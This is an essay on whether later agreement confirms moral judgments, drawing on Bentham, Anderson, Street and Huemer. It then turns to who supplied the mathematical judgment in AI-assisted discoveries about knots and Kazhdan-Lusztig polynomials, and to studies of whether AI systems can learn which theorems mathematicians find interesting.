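Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, judged acts by their effects on happiness, so he began by looking for harm in sex between men. He found none when both partners were willing. He then compared the usual objections with history. Montesquieu had written that the practice made men weak, but it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who were famous soldiers. Voltaire had warned that it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that ancient Greece had been populous, and that by this reasoning celibate monks deserved a worse punishment. He concluded that the law against it rested on disgust, and that if disgust could justify punishment, "one should never know where to stop".

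Later generations have agreed with only part of the essay. Bentham called the taste "depraved" and thought it could not lead to lasting affection. Many people who share his view of the law would find this offensive. Many of his ancient examples involve boys, whom modern law protects, so the agreement extends only to consenting adults.

Early opponents of slavery had to wait too. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked their fellow Quakers to condemn slavery, arguing that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. The local meeting passed the petition to a higher one, which passed it on again, and nobody acted. Philadelphia's Quakers did not bar members from owning slaves until 1776. Slavery is now illegal in every country.

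Later events can test the factual claims in these old arguments. The birth rate in England and Wales, for example, fell in the decade after 1967, as Voltaire might have feared. But it also fell in France and Italy, where sex between adult men had been legal for generations. Someone who thinks sex between men is wrong whatever its effects can accept all this without changing their mind.

That leaves the moral claim that it is unjust to hang a man for an act that hurts nobody. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks how we can know that the change of opinion about slavery was moral learning, without assuming that our current beliefs are correct. The same question arises about Bentham.

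### Informed agreement and consistency

Michael Smith, a moral realist, has argued that moral debate tends to produce agreement, and that this is best explained by the existence of moral facts people can discover. His argument is most convincing when people change their minds because they have learned something, such as that a practice doesn't cause the harm they feared. But *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that moral views can also converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning. People may copy a richer neighbour, or keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Realists therefore need separate evidence that people came to agree through good reasoning.

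Informed people have also agreed on things that later generations found appalling. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the forced sterilisation of people whom a state considered unfit to have children. Many educated people regarded this as progress, and a Victorian eugenicist who lived to see it would have felt vindicated.

Bentham could instead claim that his view fitted judgments his opponents already held. John Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that fit them, then revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree. English Protestants condemned the Spanish for burning Moors and the Portuguese for burning Jews. Bentham couldn't see how they could consistently do so if they thought disgust was a good enough reason to burn someone. The principle that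 disgust alone never justifies punishment covers all these cases, much as a deep theorem can connect separate fields.

But when two judgments conflict, we can restore consistency by giving up either one. A reader could also escape Bentham's argument by deciding that the Spanish had been right. Street (2006) makes the objection more general in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. When we reflect on our values, we can only test some of them against others, along with the facts. If most of them were mistaken to begin with, making them consistent need not bring us closer to the truth.

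### Trying a reform out

John Stuart Mill thought that people could learn about values from how they live. In *On Liberty* (1859) he defended the freedom to try different ways of life, which philosophers call experiments in living. He had been through one himself. His father had raised him on Bentham's theories, and at twenty he fell into a depression that he could not understand in Bentham's terms, which treated pleasures as differing only in amount. He recovered partly by reading Wordsworth's poetry. Crooked Timber's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) discusses a 1991 essay in which Anderson analyses such experiments. They test ideas of what is good, because a better idea should both explain the crisis and help to end it.

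Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, extends this to whole societies. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean. Parliament's plan for Jamaica first turned most enslaved people into "apprentices", who owed their former owners up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week. Many freed people wanted their own land and resisted any arrangement that tied them to the plantations. Anderson argues that their resistance won them more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. So the reformers also learned something from the experiment that they could not have learned from people merely agreeing with them.

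In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, a 2023 talk, Anderson proposes judging a moral change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms because they reduced their biases or tried out alternatives, we have some reason to think the new norms are better, without having to assume so at the start.

But somebody has to decide what counts as a successful experiment. Planters measured success by sugar production, which fell sharply in Jamaica after emancipation. Freed people cared more about controlling their own lives. Both groups could agree about what had happened and still disagree about whether the experiment had worked. Anderson can reply that a test is biased if it ignores the people most affected. That is surely right, but it relies on the judgment that everyone's interests count, which slave owners denied. The fact that a new arrangement lasts doesn't prove it right either.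 The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* points out that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive, and the segregation laws of the American South survived for more than half a century.

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) tries to supply a measure of success. Kitcher thinks morality began as a way of dealing with failures of altruism, in which people ignore one another's needs and their group suffers. On this view, a moral change is progress if it helps morality do this job better. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) describes such progress as an increase in functionality. A critic might object that slave societies functioned well enough to last for centuries. Kitcher can answer that owners who ignored the wishes of the enslaved were failing in altruism on a huge scale. But an owner could accept this history of morality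 and still ask why a practice that began within small bands should now protect outsiders.

### Societies that moved in the same direction

If separate societies reached the same moral conclusions, local custom couldn't explain it. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that this has happened on a large scale. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Governments have abolished slavery, given women the vote and mostly given up judicial torture. Huemer says all these changes are moves towards liberalism, by which he means respect for people's equality and dignity and opposition to needless violence. He compares this to the history of science, where early societies held very different beliefs and gradually came to agree on the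 correct ones.

The fact that many societies became more liberal is more impressive if they did so independently. Suppose that each of twenty societies has an even chance of becoming more liberal, whatever the moral truth is. The chance that all twenty do so is less than one in a million if they are independent, but one in two if nineteen of them copy the first. Real societies are somewhere in between. The British navy pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, and members of the United Nations negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected most of them. The political causes weren't independent either, since many American campaigners for women's votes had started out in the movement against slavery.

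Growing wealth might also explain the trend. Huemer objects that rich people in the past were not liberal, and that aristocrats did much of the oppressing. But *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. The post also argues that opinions may not have converged, because they could all shift in one direction and remain just as varied as before.

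Derek Parfit, who defended robust moral realism in *On What Matters* (2011), claimed more cautiously that people would largely agree in ideal conditions, in which they knew the relevant facts, had thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. No society has met these conditions, so history is only indirect evidence for the claim. Testing the claim also requires an independent way to identify distorting influences. If we count someone's view as distorted just because it differs from ours, agreement is guaranteed and so is no evidence for the claim.

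### Reforms that change their judges

People can see that a piece of mathematics is useful even if they never valued it. A programmer can use quaternions to rotate an image without sharing Hamilton's enthusiasm for them. But a successful moral reform changes the people who later assess it. Huemer accepts that most of us think slavery is wrong because our culture taught us that, and would have found it acceptable if we had grown up in the American South two hundred years ago.

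For example, suppose a reform is as likely to be right as wrong, and it wins. Its supporters then write the laws and the schoolbooks. The chance that people will endorse the reform a century later might be 95% if it was right and 90% if it was wrong. Their endorsement would then raise the chance that it was right from 50% to only about 51%.

One reply is that training also shapes how mathematicians judge mathematics. Students learn to admire Euclid's proof from teachers who admire it, and later teach their own students to do the same. This is a fair point about elegance, because mathematicians have little besides their trained responses to judge it by. It is much weaker for usefulness, because no amount of training could have made Newton's theory account for the drift in Mercury's orbit.

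People whose views were not shaped by the reform are more promising witnesses. Enslaved people objected to slavery long before any law supported them. John Newton captained slave ships before he became a clergyman, and in 1788 he published an attack on the slave trade. He had grown up in a country that took slavery for granted, so his upbringing can't easily explain his change of mind. Conversions are not conclusive, since people also convert to cults. But if many well-informed people give up a practice that benefits them, and few return to it, their agreement is much better evidence than that of people who learned the same view at school.

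Bentham's case has a small advantage here because his essay stayed in manuscript, so the people who campaigned for reform in the 1960s had not simply learned their opinion from it. But they knew his published work and Mill's, so their agreement with him was not entirely independent.

### Evolution and the direction of moral change

Even witnesses from different cultures share an evolutionary history. An evolutionary debunking argument casts doubt on our moral beliefs on the grounds that natural selection would have led us to hold them whether or not they were true. Street uses one against realists, who think that some truths about value hold independently of all our attitudes. She thinks selection strongly influenced our considered opinions indirectly, by shaping more basic tendencies such as the urge to protect our children or return a favour. If we had evolved to be more like lions, whose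 males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably have very different views about infanticide.

Realists have to explain how these tendencies are related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Realists could instead suggest that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a simpler one. People who feel that they ought to return favours tend to get more help, so the feeling spreads whether or not it is correct. The belief that a lion is nearby, by contrast, is useful mainly when it is true.

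Huemer answers that natural selection can't explain the direction in which values have moved. It may well explain why people favour their own families and despise outsiders, but liberal values go against these biases. Values also changed much too fast for genetics to explain. American segregation laws ended in the 1960s, for example, and nobody attributes this to racists having fewer children. Huemer argues that if evolution discredits the older, less liberal values, we have more reason to trust the ones that replaced them.

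Huemer thinks people have a fallible ability to recognise moral truths, just as they have one for mathematical truths. He says it works slowly because few people can think far outside their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Once society had accepted as much toleration as Locke wanted, others could more easily see that atheists deserved it too.

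The speed of moral change is a good objection to the view that genes fix our moral opinions, but Street allows for the influence of culture and reflection. The more serious rival to Huemer's account is a cultural explanation that doesn't appeal to moral truth, which can also explain more about the timing of moral change. The Germantown petition shows that people understood the case against slavery long before most governments acted on it. Wage labour later offered a practical alternative, and people whom the law had excluded gained a public voice and used it to point out inconsistencies. Huemer's explanation assumes that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, which is what a sceptic doubts.

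Huemer also points out that numbers don't cause our beliefs about them, yet we have mathematical knowledge. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can know only about things that affect us. But we can check a theorem by going through its proof, whereas we mostly have to check moral intuitions against other intuitions.

### What each view should make of delayed agreement

Robust moral realists should treat later agreement as fallible evidence that a judgment was right. They think agreement can't make a judgment true, and it supports one only if people came to agree by responding to good reasons, for example after learning new facts or listening to victims. Realists should also expect today's consensus to contain serious mistakes, and someone who is being ignored may already have noticed a few of them.

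Agreement matters more on a response-dependent view, because what is wrong then depends on how suitable judges would respond. But people aren't suitable judges just because they were born later. If wrongness depended on the actual responses of each period, hanging men for sodomy would have been just in 1785 and become unjust as opinion changed, and Bentham would have been mistaken when he wrote. Defenders of the view can avoid this by asking what people would think if they were well informed and reflected carefully. Modern agreement is then a clue to what Bentham's contemporaries would have concluded under those conditions. Street counts such views as anti-realist if they make moral truth depend on our attitudes, and she thinks they escape her dilemma, because it is no coincidence that our values match the truth if the truth depends on what we value.

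Expressivists can still call the abolition of slavery progress, since this expresses their own commitment to equality. They can also be somewhat reassured that this commitment has survived criticism and new information. Albersmeier notes that Jesse Prinz, another anti-realist, explains apparent moral progress by non-moral standards, such as whether a new set of values is more consistent than the old one. An error theorist can agree that Bentham's opponents were inconsistent and wrong about the population of ancient Greece, but must deny that later generations confirmed any moral fact.

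## Who supplied the judgment in the 2021 AI-guided discoveries about knots and symmetry?

Historians can't easily separate the many influences that led people to agree with Bentham, but a mathematical collaboration can leave a clearer record of who decided what. In December 2021 a team from DeepMind, Oxford and Sydney published two discoveries, one about knots and one about symmetry, that neural networks had helped them make. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) call the results "both interesting and deep" in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. Unlike systems that score how interesting a theorem is, these networks only predicted properties of knots and permutations, so the judgment that the results were interesting and deep must have come from somewhere else.

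### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if someone could move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. Topologists tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop moves.

The signature is an algebraic invariant. Every knot is the edge of some surface, and topologists use a table of numbers to record how loops on that surface wind around one another. The signature is a single even whole number calculated from this table. It is 0 for an unknotted loop. The trefoil, the simplest real knot, has two mirror-image forms, one with signature 2 and the other with signature −2.

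Other invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural geometry, called hyperbolic, that gives it a finite volume even though it narrows endlessly towards the knot. A thin layer wrapped around the knot is shaped like the surface of a doughnut. If we cut this layer open and flatten it, we get a parallelogram. One side, the meridian, loops once around the string, and the other, the longitude, runs the whole length of the knot. If we lay the longitude along the horizontal axis, an ordinary number *λ* gives its length, and a complex number *μ* gives the length and direction of the meridian.

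Before 2021 nobody knew of a connection between the signature and these hyperbolic measurements.

### From 2.7 million knots to a theorem

The team guessed that geometric measurements would predict some algebraic invariant. They chose the signature partly because it is well understood, easy to calculate for large knots, and a whole number, which suits a neural network. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, divides the knot project into eleven steps in his review *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021).

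The mathematicians first chose about a dozen geometric measurements. Specialised software calculated these and the signature for about 2.7 million knots. The team then trained a neural network, a program with many numbers that are adjusted to fit examples, to predict the signature from the measurements alone. On knots held back from training, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2.

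This accuracy didn't show which measurements mattered. To find out, the team used gradient saliency, which measures how much the network's error changes when one input changes slightly. For an input *x*ᵢ and a set of *N* knots, the score is

*r*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *L* is the error on one knot. If a network's output were 2*a* + 0.1*b*, for example, *a* would score 20 times as high as *b*. Three quantities stood out, namely *λ* and the real and imaginary parts of *μ*. A second network that received only these three did about as well as the first. That is better evidence than the scores, since a network can be sensitive to an input it doesn't need.

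The mathematicians then thought about what the three numbers describe, and combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope = Re(*λ*/*μ*),

where Re means the real part. To picture it, walk away from the meridian at a right angle until you meet the meridian again. You have then travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and the slope is that multiple. When the team plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay near a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A linear formula that used only the slope matched the network's 78%.

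Take an invented knot with *λ* = 14 and *μ* = 0.7 + 0.8*i*. Its slope is

14 × 0.7/(0.7² + 0.8²) = 9.8/1.13 ≈ 8.67.

Half of this is about 4.3. Signatures are always even, so the best guess is 4.

The team's first conjecture was that twice the signature *σ* differs from the slope by no more than the volume allows:

|2*σ* − slope| < *c*₁ vol + *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants. Several large collections of knots fitted this. But the mathematicians realised that knots made from heavily twisted strands might not, and the team built about 36,000 of these specifically to break the conjecture. Some of them did. The mathematicians repaired it by adding the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. They proved that there is a constant *c* such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

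|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* · vol · inj⁻³.

The theorem allows much more variation than the data show. Suppose the invented knot has a volume of 10 and an injectivity radius of 0.5, and let *c* be 0.3, which Davies and colleagues consider a reasonable guess for its largest possible value. The bound is then 0.3 × 10 × 8 = 24, so the signature could be any even number from −6 to 16.

### Graphs without labels

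The second discovery concerns permutations, the ways of putting *n* objects in order. Swapping two numbers that are in increasing order, such as any two in 1234, puts a permutation further out of order. In a graph of all the permutations, each such swap is an arrow. The Bruhat interval between two permutations is the part of this graph that lies on some route from the lower one to the higher one.

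In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig attached a polynomial to each such pair of permutations. For 1234 and 3412 it is 1 + *q*. These polynomials carry information about how complicated symmetries break down into simple ones, but the usual way to calculate them is a long recursion that uses the permutations. The combinatorial invariance conjecture, which Lusztig and Matthew Dyer proposed independently in the 1980s, says that the permutations are unnecessary because the dots and arrows determine the polynomial even without any labels.

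Some of the graphs have hundreds of thousands of dots, too many for anyone to get a feeling for. A neural network given the unlabelled graphs predicted the polynomials' coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy. When the team gave it a smaller graph that earlier research had suggested, accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99%. The team then used gradient saliency to find the parts of the graphs that most influenced the predictions. Swaps involving the first or last object were unexpectedly common in those parts, although the network had never received the labels that identify those swaps.

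This led the mathematicians to split each interval into two parts. One is a hypercube, a square or cube extended to any number of dimensions, and the other is an interval for permutations of one fewer object. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2021) proves a formula that calculates the polynomial from the two parts. The proof covers one standard way of splitting the interval, which depends on the labels. But the formula gave the right answer for every hypercube splitting the team tried, in about three million intervals. If it works for all such splittings, the polynomial can be calculated without the labels, and combinatorial invariance follows for permutations.

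### Who did what

| Step | Knots | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Mathematicians, partly to suit the network | Mathematicians, from a conjecture of the 1980s |
| Choice of inputs | Mathematicians | Mathematicians, using the network's accuracy to compare options |
| Detection | Network and saliency scores | Network and saliency scores |
| Definition | Mathematicians (natural slope) | Mathematicians (hypercube decomposition) |
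| Choice of conjecture | Mathematicians, after one failure | Mathematicians |
| Proof | Mathematicians | Mathematicians |

Davis thinks this record doesn't support the paper's larger claims. By his count, machine learning was used in only two of the eleven steps in the knot project, and it showed only that three measurements largely predict the signature. He finds a network with about 200,000 adjustable numbers a strange tool for such a simple relation, and thinks ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. He accepts that the network contributed much more to the work on permutations, where the graphs were enormous and the relation was complex. Even there, he says, nearly every stage needed deep mathematical knowledge, and he would like to know how many ways of feeding the graphs to the network the team tried before one worked.

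Later work supports him about the knots. In 2024 Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues reanalysed the knot data with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single number. With only about 200 adjustable numbers, it reached 81.6% accuracy and pointed to the same three quantities. When they also ran the method without choosing a target in advance, it found three relations, all already known. One was the link between the signature and the cusp measurements, and another was the formula for the volume of the region near the knot. The output gave no sign that the first was a discovery and the second was routine.

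Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". He says an intuitive grasp of a fact makes it seem right by connecting it to something familiar, such as space or motion. Teachers don't try to give students this kind of grasp by telling them that a pattern holds in a certain percentage of millions of examples, and that is all the network provided.

That is true, but a bare pattern can still guide someone's intuition. Tables of primes led Gauss to conjecture the prime number theorem, though they didn't explain why primes thin out. Davis says that advice about which features matter is "not to be sneezed at", so much of this disagreement is about a word. But he goes too far in saying that the networks mainly marked many possible conjectures as false. Davies and colleagues warn that a network may fail to find a pattern because the pattern is too complicated for it, so failure is a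 weak reason to stop looking, even though success is a good reason to look harder.

### A pattern nobody was looking for

The knot theorists suspected a connection before they trained any models. Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov had no such hypothesis when they found the "murmurations" of elliptic curves in 2022.

For an elliptic curve and a prime *p*, mathematicians count the solutions when only remainders on division by *p* matter, then subtract the count from *p*. For example, the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x* has 7 solutions when *p* is 5, so the result is −2. Some of the group had trained programs to predict a curve's rank from such numbers. The rank measures roughly how many independent solutions in fractions the curve has. The programs did very well, which wasn't a complete surprise because number theorists already expected curves of higher rank to have more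 solutions for a typical prime.

While trying to understand why the programs succeeded, the group averaged the numbers over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar complexity, and plotted the averages against *p*. The averages for rank 0 and rank 1 rose and fell in waves, moving in opposite directions, and the shape reminded people of flocks of starlings. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for the same effect in a related family of modular forms.

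Machine learning led the group to look at these numbers, but the plot needs only averages, and anyone with a large table of elliptic curves could have drawn it years earlier. The decisive judgment was that the waves in the plot deserved an explanation. A program could have used the same data to predict rank accurately without anyone noticing the waves.

### Was "deep" the right word?

The knot theorem has at least one of the signs of depth that the editors of the Irvine papers listed, because it connects two apparently separate fields. One consequence is that the signature limits which ways of cutting out a tube around the knot and gluing it back can destroy the hyperbolic geometry. Davies and colleagues expected many other applications, as people usually do for their own theorems. They admitted that a version without the injectivity radius would be better.

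The hypercube idea is a fairer test because people outside the original team took it up. Grant Barkley and Christian Gaetz adapted it in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023) to prove the invariance conjecture for one class of intervals. Barkley and Gaetz (2024) then proved the original team's hypercube conjecture for every interval that starts from the unshuffled order, the first non-trivial class for which it was proved. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) lists the idea among the "important new inputs" to a forty-year-old problem and builds a new conjecture on it. In May 2026, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* still called the approach very promising.

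That is real fruitfulness, though some of it may be due to publicity. Davis points out that the 2021 results became famous because of the use of AI, not their mathematical merit. A good idea in an ordinary paper might have attracted fewer people.

Barkley and Gaetz's next success relied less on hypercubes. In 2026, with Thomas Lam, they proved that the unlabelled graph determines the coefficient of *q*, such as the 4 in 1 + 4*q* + *q*². Their proof covers all Coxeter groups, a large family of symmetry groups that includes the permutations. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, the DeepMind approach "generated a lot of excitement" when the two began working on the conjecture in 2022, but the new proof came from ideas of Dyer and Leonardo Patimo. The 2021 paper may have helped bring them to the problem without supplying the method that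 worked.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an internal model's proof of the whole conjecture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof was part of a batch covering 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

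If the graph determines the polynomial, the pattern that the 2021 network detected wasn't a coincidence in its examples. Hypercubes still may not be the right way to understand the pattern, because the formula could fail for some hypercube splittings even though the conjecture is true. Work on the subject continues. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026), in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, study a stronger conjecture that remains unsettled. Caselli and Marietti had already drafted *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026) when OpenAI's manuscript appeared. The conjecture had been their main motivation, but they wrote that their approach was of independent interest regardless of what happened to the manuscript. They now need another reason to value it, such as its algorithm for calculating certain polynomials.

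### When the machine writes the proofs

By 2026, AI systems were doing some of the work that people had done in 2021. In *Reflection subgroups and the Lookup Conjecture* (2026), which addresses a related problem, mathematicians devised the overall approach to one theorem and GPT-6 Astra supplied several of the proofs it needed. For one theorem in Esposito and colleagues' paper, AI models suggested both the statement and the proof.

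*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the 2021 method. A language model chooses something for a small network to predict, generates the data, trains the network and examines it. It then produces a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof. One result restricted how combinatorial invariance could fail in the smallest case then open, but OpenAI's proof has since made that result unnecessary.

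Zeng and colleagues also tested whether looking inside a network helps, which is relevant to Davis's doubts. Two agents had to write a rule for choosing a swap that keeps a certain count above zero. Both saw a network's predictions, but only one also saw how those predictions changed when the researchers altered part of the network's internal workings. On 249 new pairs of examples, the rule based on predictions alone was right about both examples in 174 pairs, and the other rule was right about both in 214. This was a single comparison, but it suggests that researchers can get more from a network than a percentage and a list of features. In other cases the same kind of examination only confirmed known facts.

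People still chose the broad questions. Zeng and colleagues took five from a well-known survey by Richard Stanley, partly because mathematicians already agreed that they were interesting. In the investigation they describe at greatest length, the agent studied when certain counts of geometric arrangements are zero. One test for this checks only some of the dimensions involved, and the agent kept finding zeros that the test would miss unless it checked five dimensions, then six, then seven. The researchers told the agent to look for a construction that would work for every size. It found one, which proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough. Without that instruction, it might have gone on collecting larger examples, and a proof checker could have confirmed each one.

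## Can AI systems learn which theorems mathematicians find interesting?

An AI system that explores mathematics without human guidance has to judge which of its correct results are worth keeping. Programmers first tried to write rules for this by hand, and researchers now also train systems on mathematicians' past choices.

### From hand-written rules to FERMAT

The programmers of AM, Graffiti and HR, three mathematical discovery programs, decided in advance what made something interesting. Douglas Lenat's AM, the Automated Mathematician, explored sets and whole numbers in the 1970s with 243 hand-written rules of thumb. It rated a concept partly by its number of examples and its links to highly rated concepts, and it rediscovered the primes. Silvère Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* describes two successors. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, kept only the conjectures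 that earlier ones didn't imply. Simon Colton's HR, from 2000, scored concepts for qualities such as novelty and comprehensibility.

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of interestingness instead. Their environment, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and has nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures, which a separate prover tries to settle. One rule turns "*x* times *z* equals *y*" into "there is some *z* for which *x* times *z* equals *y*", which means that *x* divides *y*. Another rule counts, so it can give the number of divisors of *y*, and the primes are the numbers with exactly two. The rules also produce countless useless definitions, so the system needs a score for choosing which ones to develop.

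A language model writes these scores as short programs, and an evolutionary procedure keeps and modifies the programs that lead FERMAT to the most items on a fixed list. The list for number theory has 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and the list for finite fields has 67 items. FERMAT receives a reward of 1 for reaching a listed item and 0 otherwise.

Starting from basic arithmetic, the best evolved programs reached an average of about 24 of the 180 items in a minute. The best of HR's measures, which scores concepts higher if they take few steps to build, reached 8.6, and random choices reached 4.4. FERMAT rediscovered addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors starting with only zero, the next number and equality. From basic arithmetic it also found powers and primes, but it found few of the listed conjectures. In the field with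 27 elements, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but never conjectured that the answer is always zero.

The people who wrote the textbook selected most of what FERMAT earns rewards for finding, so Gangloff isn't quite right that its measure comes from the system's own exploration and not from what people select. If FERMAT invented a concept better than anything in the book, it would earn nothing, just as it would for nonsense. Its scores therefore show how well it can rediscover concepts that people already have.

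### Comparing people's ratings with models' ratings

A more direct approach is to ask people and language models to rate the same mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Shubhra Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people online who had studied some mathematics at college. Each person saw ten of 18 problems, most of them taken or adapted from American school competitions. After thinking about each problem for at least a minute, they rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

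The researchers compared average ratings using *R*², the share of the variation in one set of averages that a straight-line fit to the other explains. A perfect fit scores 1. *R*² between models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When the researchers split the people into random halves and compared the halves, they got 0.72, which they treat as the ceiling.

The best models passed this ceiling, but that doesn't mean they understood people's interests better than people do. Each model's ratings were compared with the average of the whole group, which is less noisy than the average of half of it, and with only 18 problems, luck could have affected the results a lot. One of the problems was "What is 28 + 13?", which takes very little taste to recognize as dull.

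The models' interest ratings also tracked their difficulty ratings much more closely than people's did. *R*² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for an individual person. It was 0.9 or more for the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and below 0.8 for only two of the other models. A model could therefore match people's average interest ratings fairly well by assessing little more than how hard a problem looks. Apparent difficulty would be a poor guide to interest, however, for problems like the domino puzzle, which is easy and delightful, or for a long calculation that is hard and tedious.

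People also disagreed with one another more than a typical model disagreed with itself. When the human raters were split into two halves, each rating had to move by an average of 9.5 points to turn one half's ratings of a problem into the other's. By the same measure, the model closest to the human ratings was Mistral 7B, a small model, at 12.4 points, while GPT-5 was 21.2 points away. Mishra and colleagues reduced the distance to 9.1 points by pooling four models. They also asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much various reasons, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter to them. The competitors' answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts.

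The least encouraging result concerns AI-written problems. A new group of 30 people found these fairly interesting, with average ratings of about 60 out of 100. But the best-matching model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with theirs (*R*² of about 0.11), which could be due to chance. An automatic judge would be most useful for sorting what AI systems produce, but the models' agreement with people on human-written problems did not carry over to these. The study was small, however, and none of its groups consisted of research mathematicians.

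### Learning from what mathematicians single out

Gangloff infers interest from what mathematicians do rather than from ratings. Files in Lean's library Mathlib usually open with a description, and many of these descriptions list the file's main results. Gangloff treats a theorem's inclusion in such a list as evidence that the contributors found it interesting. Of about 237,000 theorems written by people, 3,205 appear in these lists of main results. He also looks at whether a theorem appears on lists such as Freek Wiedijk's "100 theorems" and whether its description calls it by a name.

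These selections are imperfect evidence. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and a famous author's result is more likely to get a name. But people made these choices for their own reasons, without a researcher asking them to.

He then describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can calculate as soon as somebody has proved it. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how unlikely its wording is according to a language model. Others concern the proof, such as its length relative to the statement's, the length of the chain of results it depends on, and how many areas of mathematics those results come from. A statistical model learns a weight for each feature, and a theorem's score is the weighted sum of its features.

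He measured success with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random selected theorem above a random unselected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, he asked a language model released in 2024 to rate each theorem's significance from 0 to 9, with the theorem's name hidden.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
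| Height of the chain beneath | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature does as well as all 15 together, which counts against defining interest by one quantity, such as compression. Adding later use to the features makes almost no difference. Combining the features with the language model works best, so each must pick up something the other misses.

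The features include information about the proof, so a fair comparison requires showing the language model the proofs too. When Gangloff did this for about 24,000 theorems, the model scored 0.761 on main results and the features scored 0.748, a difference too small to show which is better. On curated lists the model was clearly ahead. Gangloff thinks this is because it has learned the canon, meaning the theorems that people teach and put on lists of landmarks. A theorem's place in the canon is a fact about the community, so no description of the theorem and its proof could contain it.

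An AUROC of 0.783 is also less useful than it sounds when very few theorems are worth selecting. In a subject with 10,000 unselected theorems, about 2,170 would on average rank above a given main result, so a mathematician reading down the list from the top would still have to get through many routine lemmas.

### Shared weights and personal ones

The three kinds of selection come from different groups, so Gangloff can ask whether they value the same things. He splits each group's weights into a shared part and a deviation. If one group gave height a weight of 5 and another gave it 7, for example, the shared weight would be 6 and the deviations −1 and 1. He then measures how much of a group's signal survives if we drop its deviation:

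share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve. For main results, the shared weights reach 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so the share is

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 ≈ 91%.

The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights favour theorems that differ from earlier ones, rest on a deep chain of results from several areas, and have proofs that are long relative to their statements. These weights describe a tendency rather than a definition, since Euclid's theorem on the primes has a very short proof.

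These percentages slightly overstate the agreement, because the shared weights were partly fitted to the selections they are tested on. A harder test is to fit the weights to one group's choices and use them to predict another's. Weights fitted only to named theorems reach 0.706 on main results. By the same formula, that is a share of 73%, which is still a lot of agreement.

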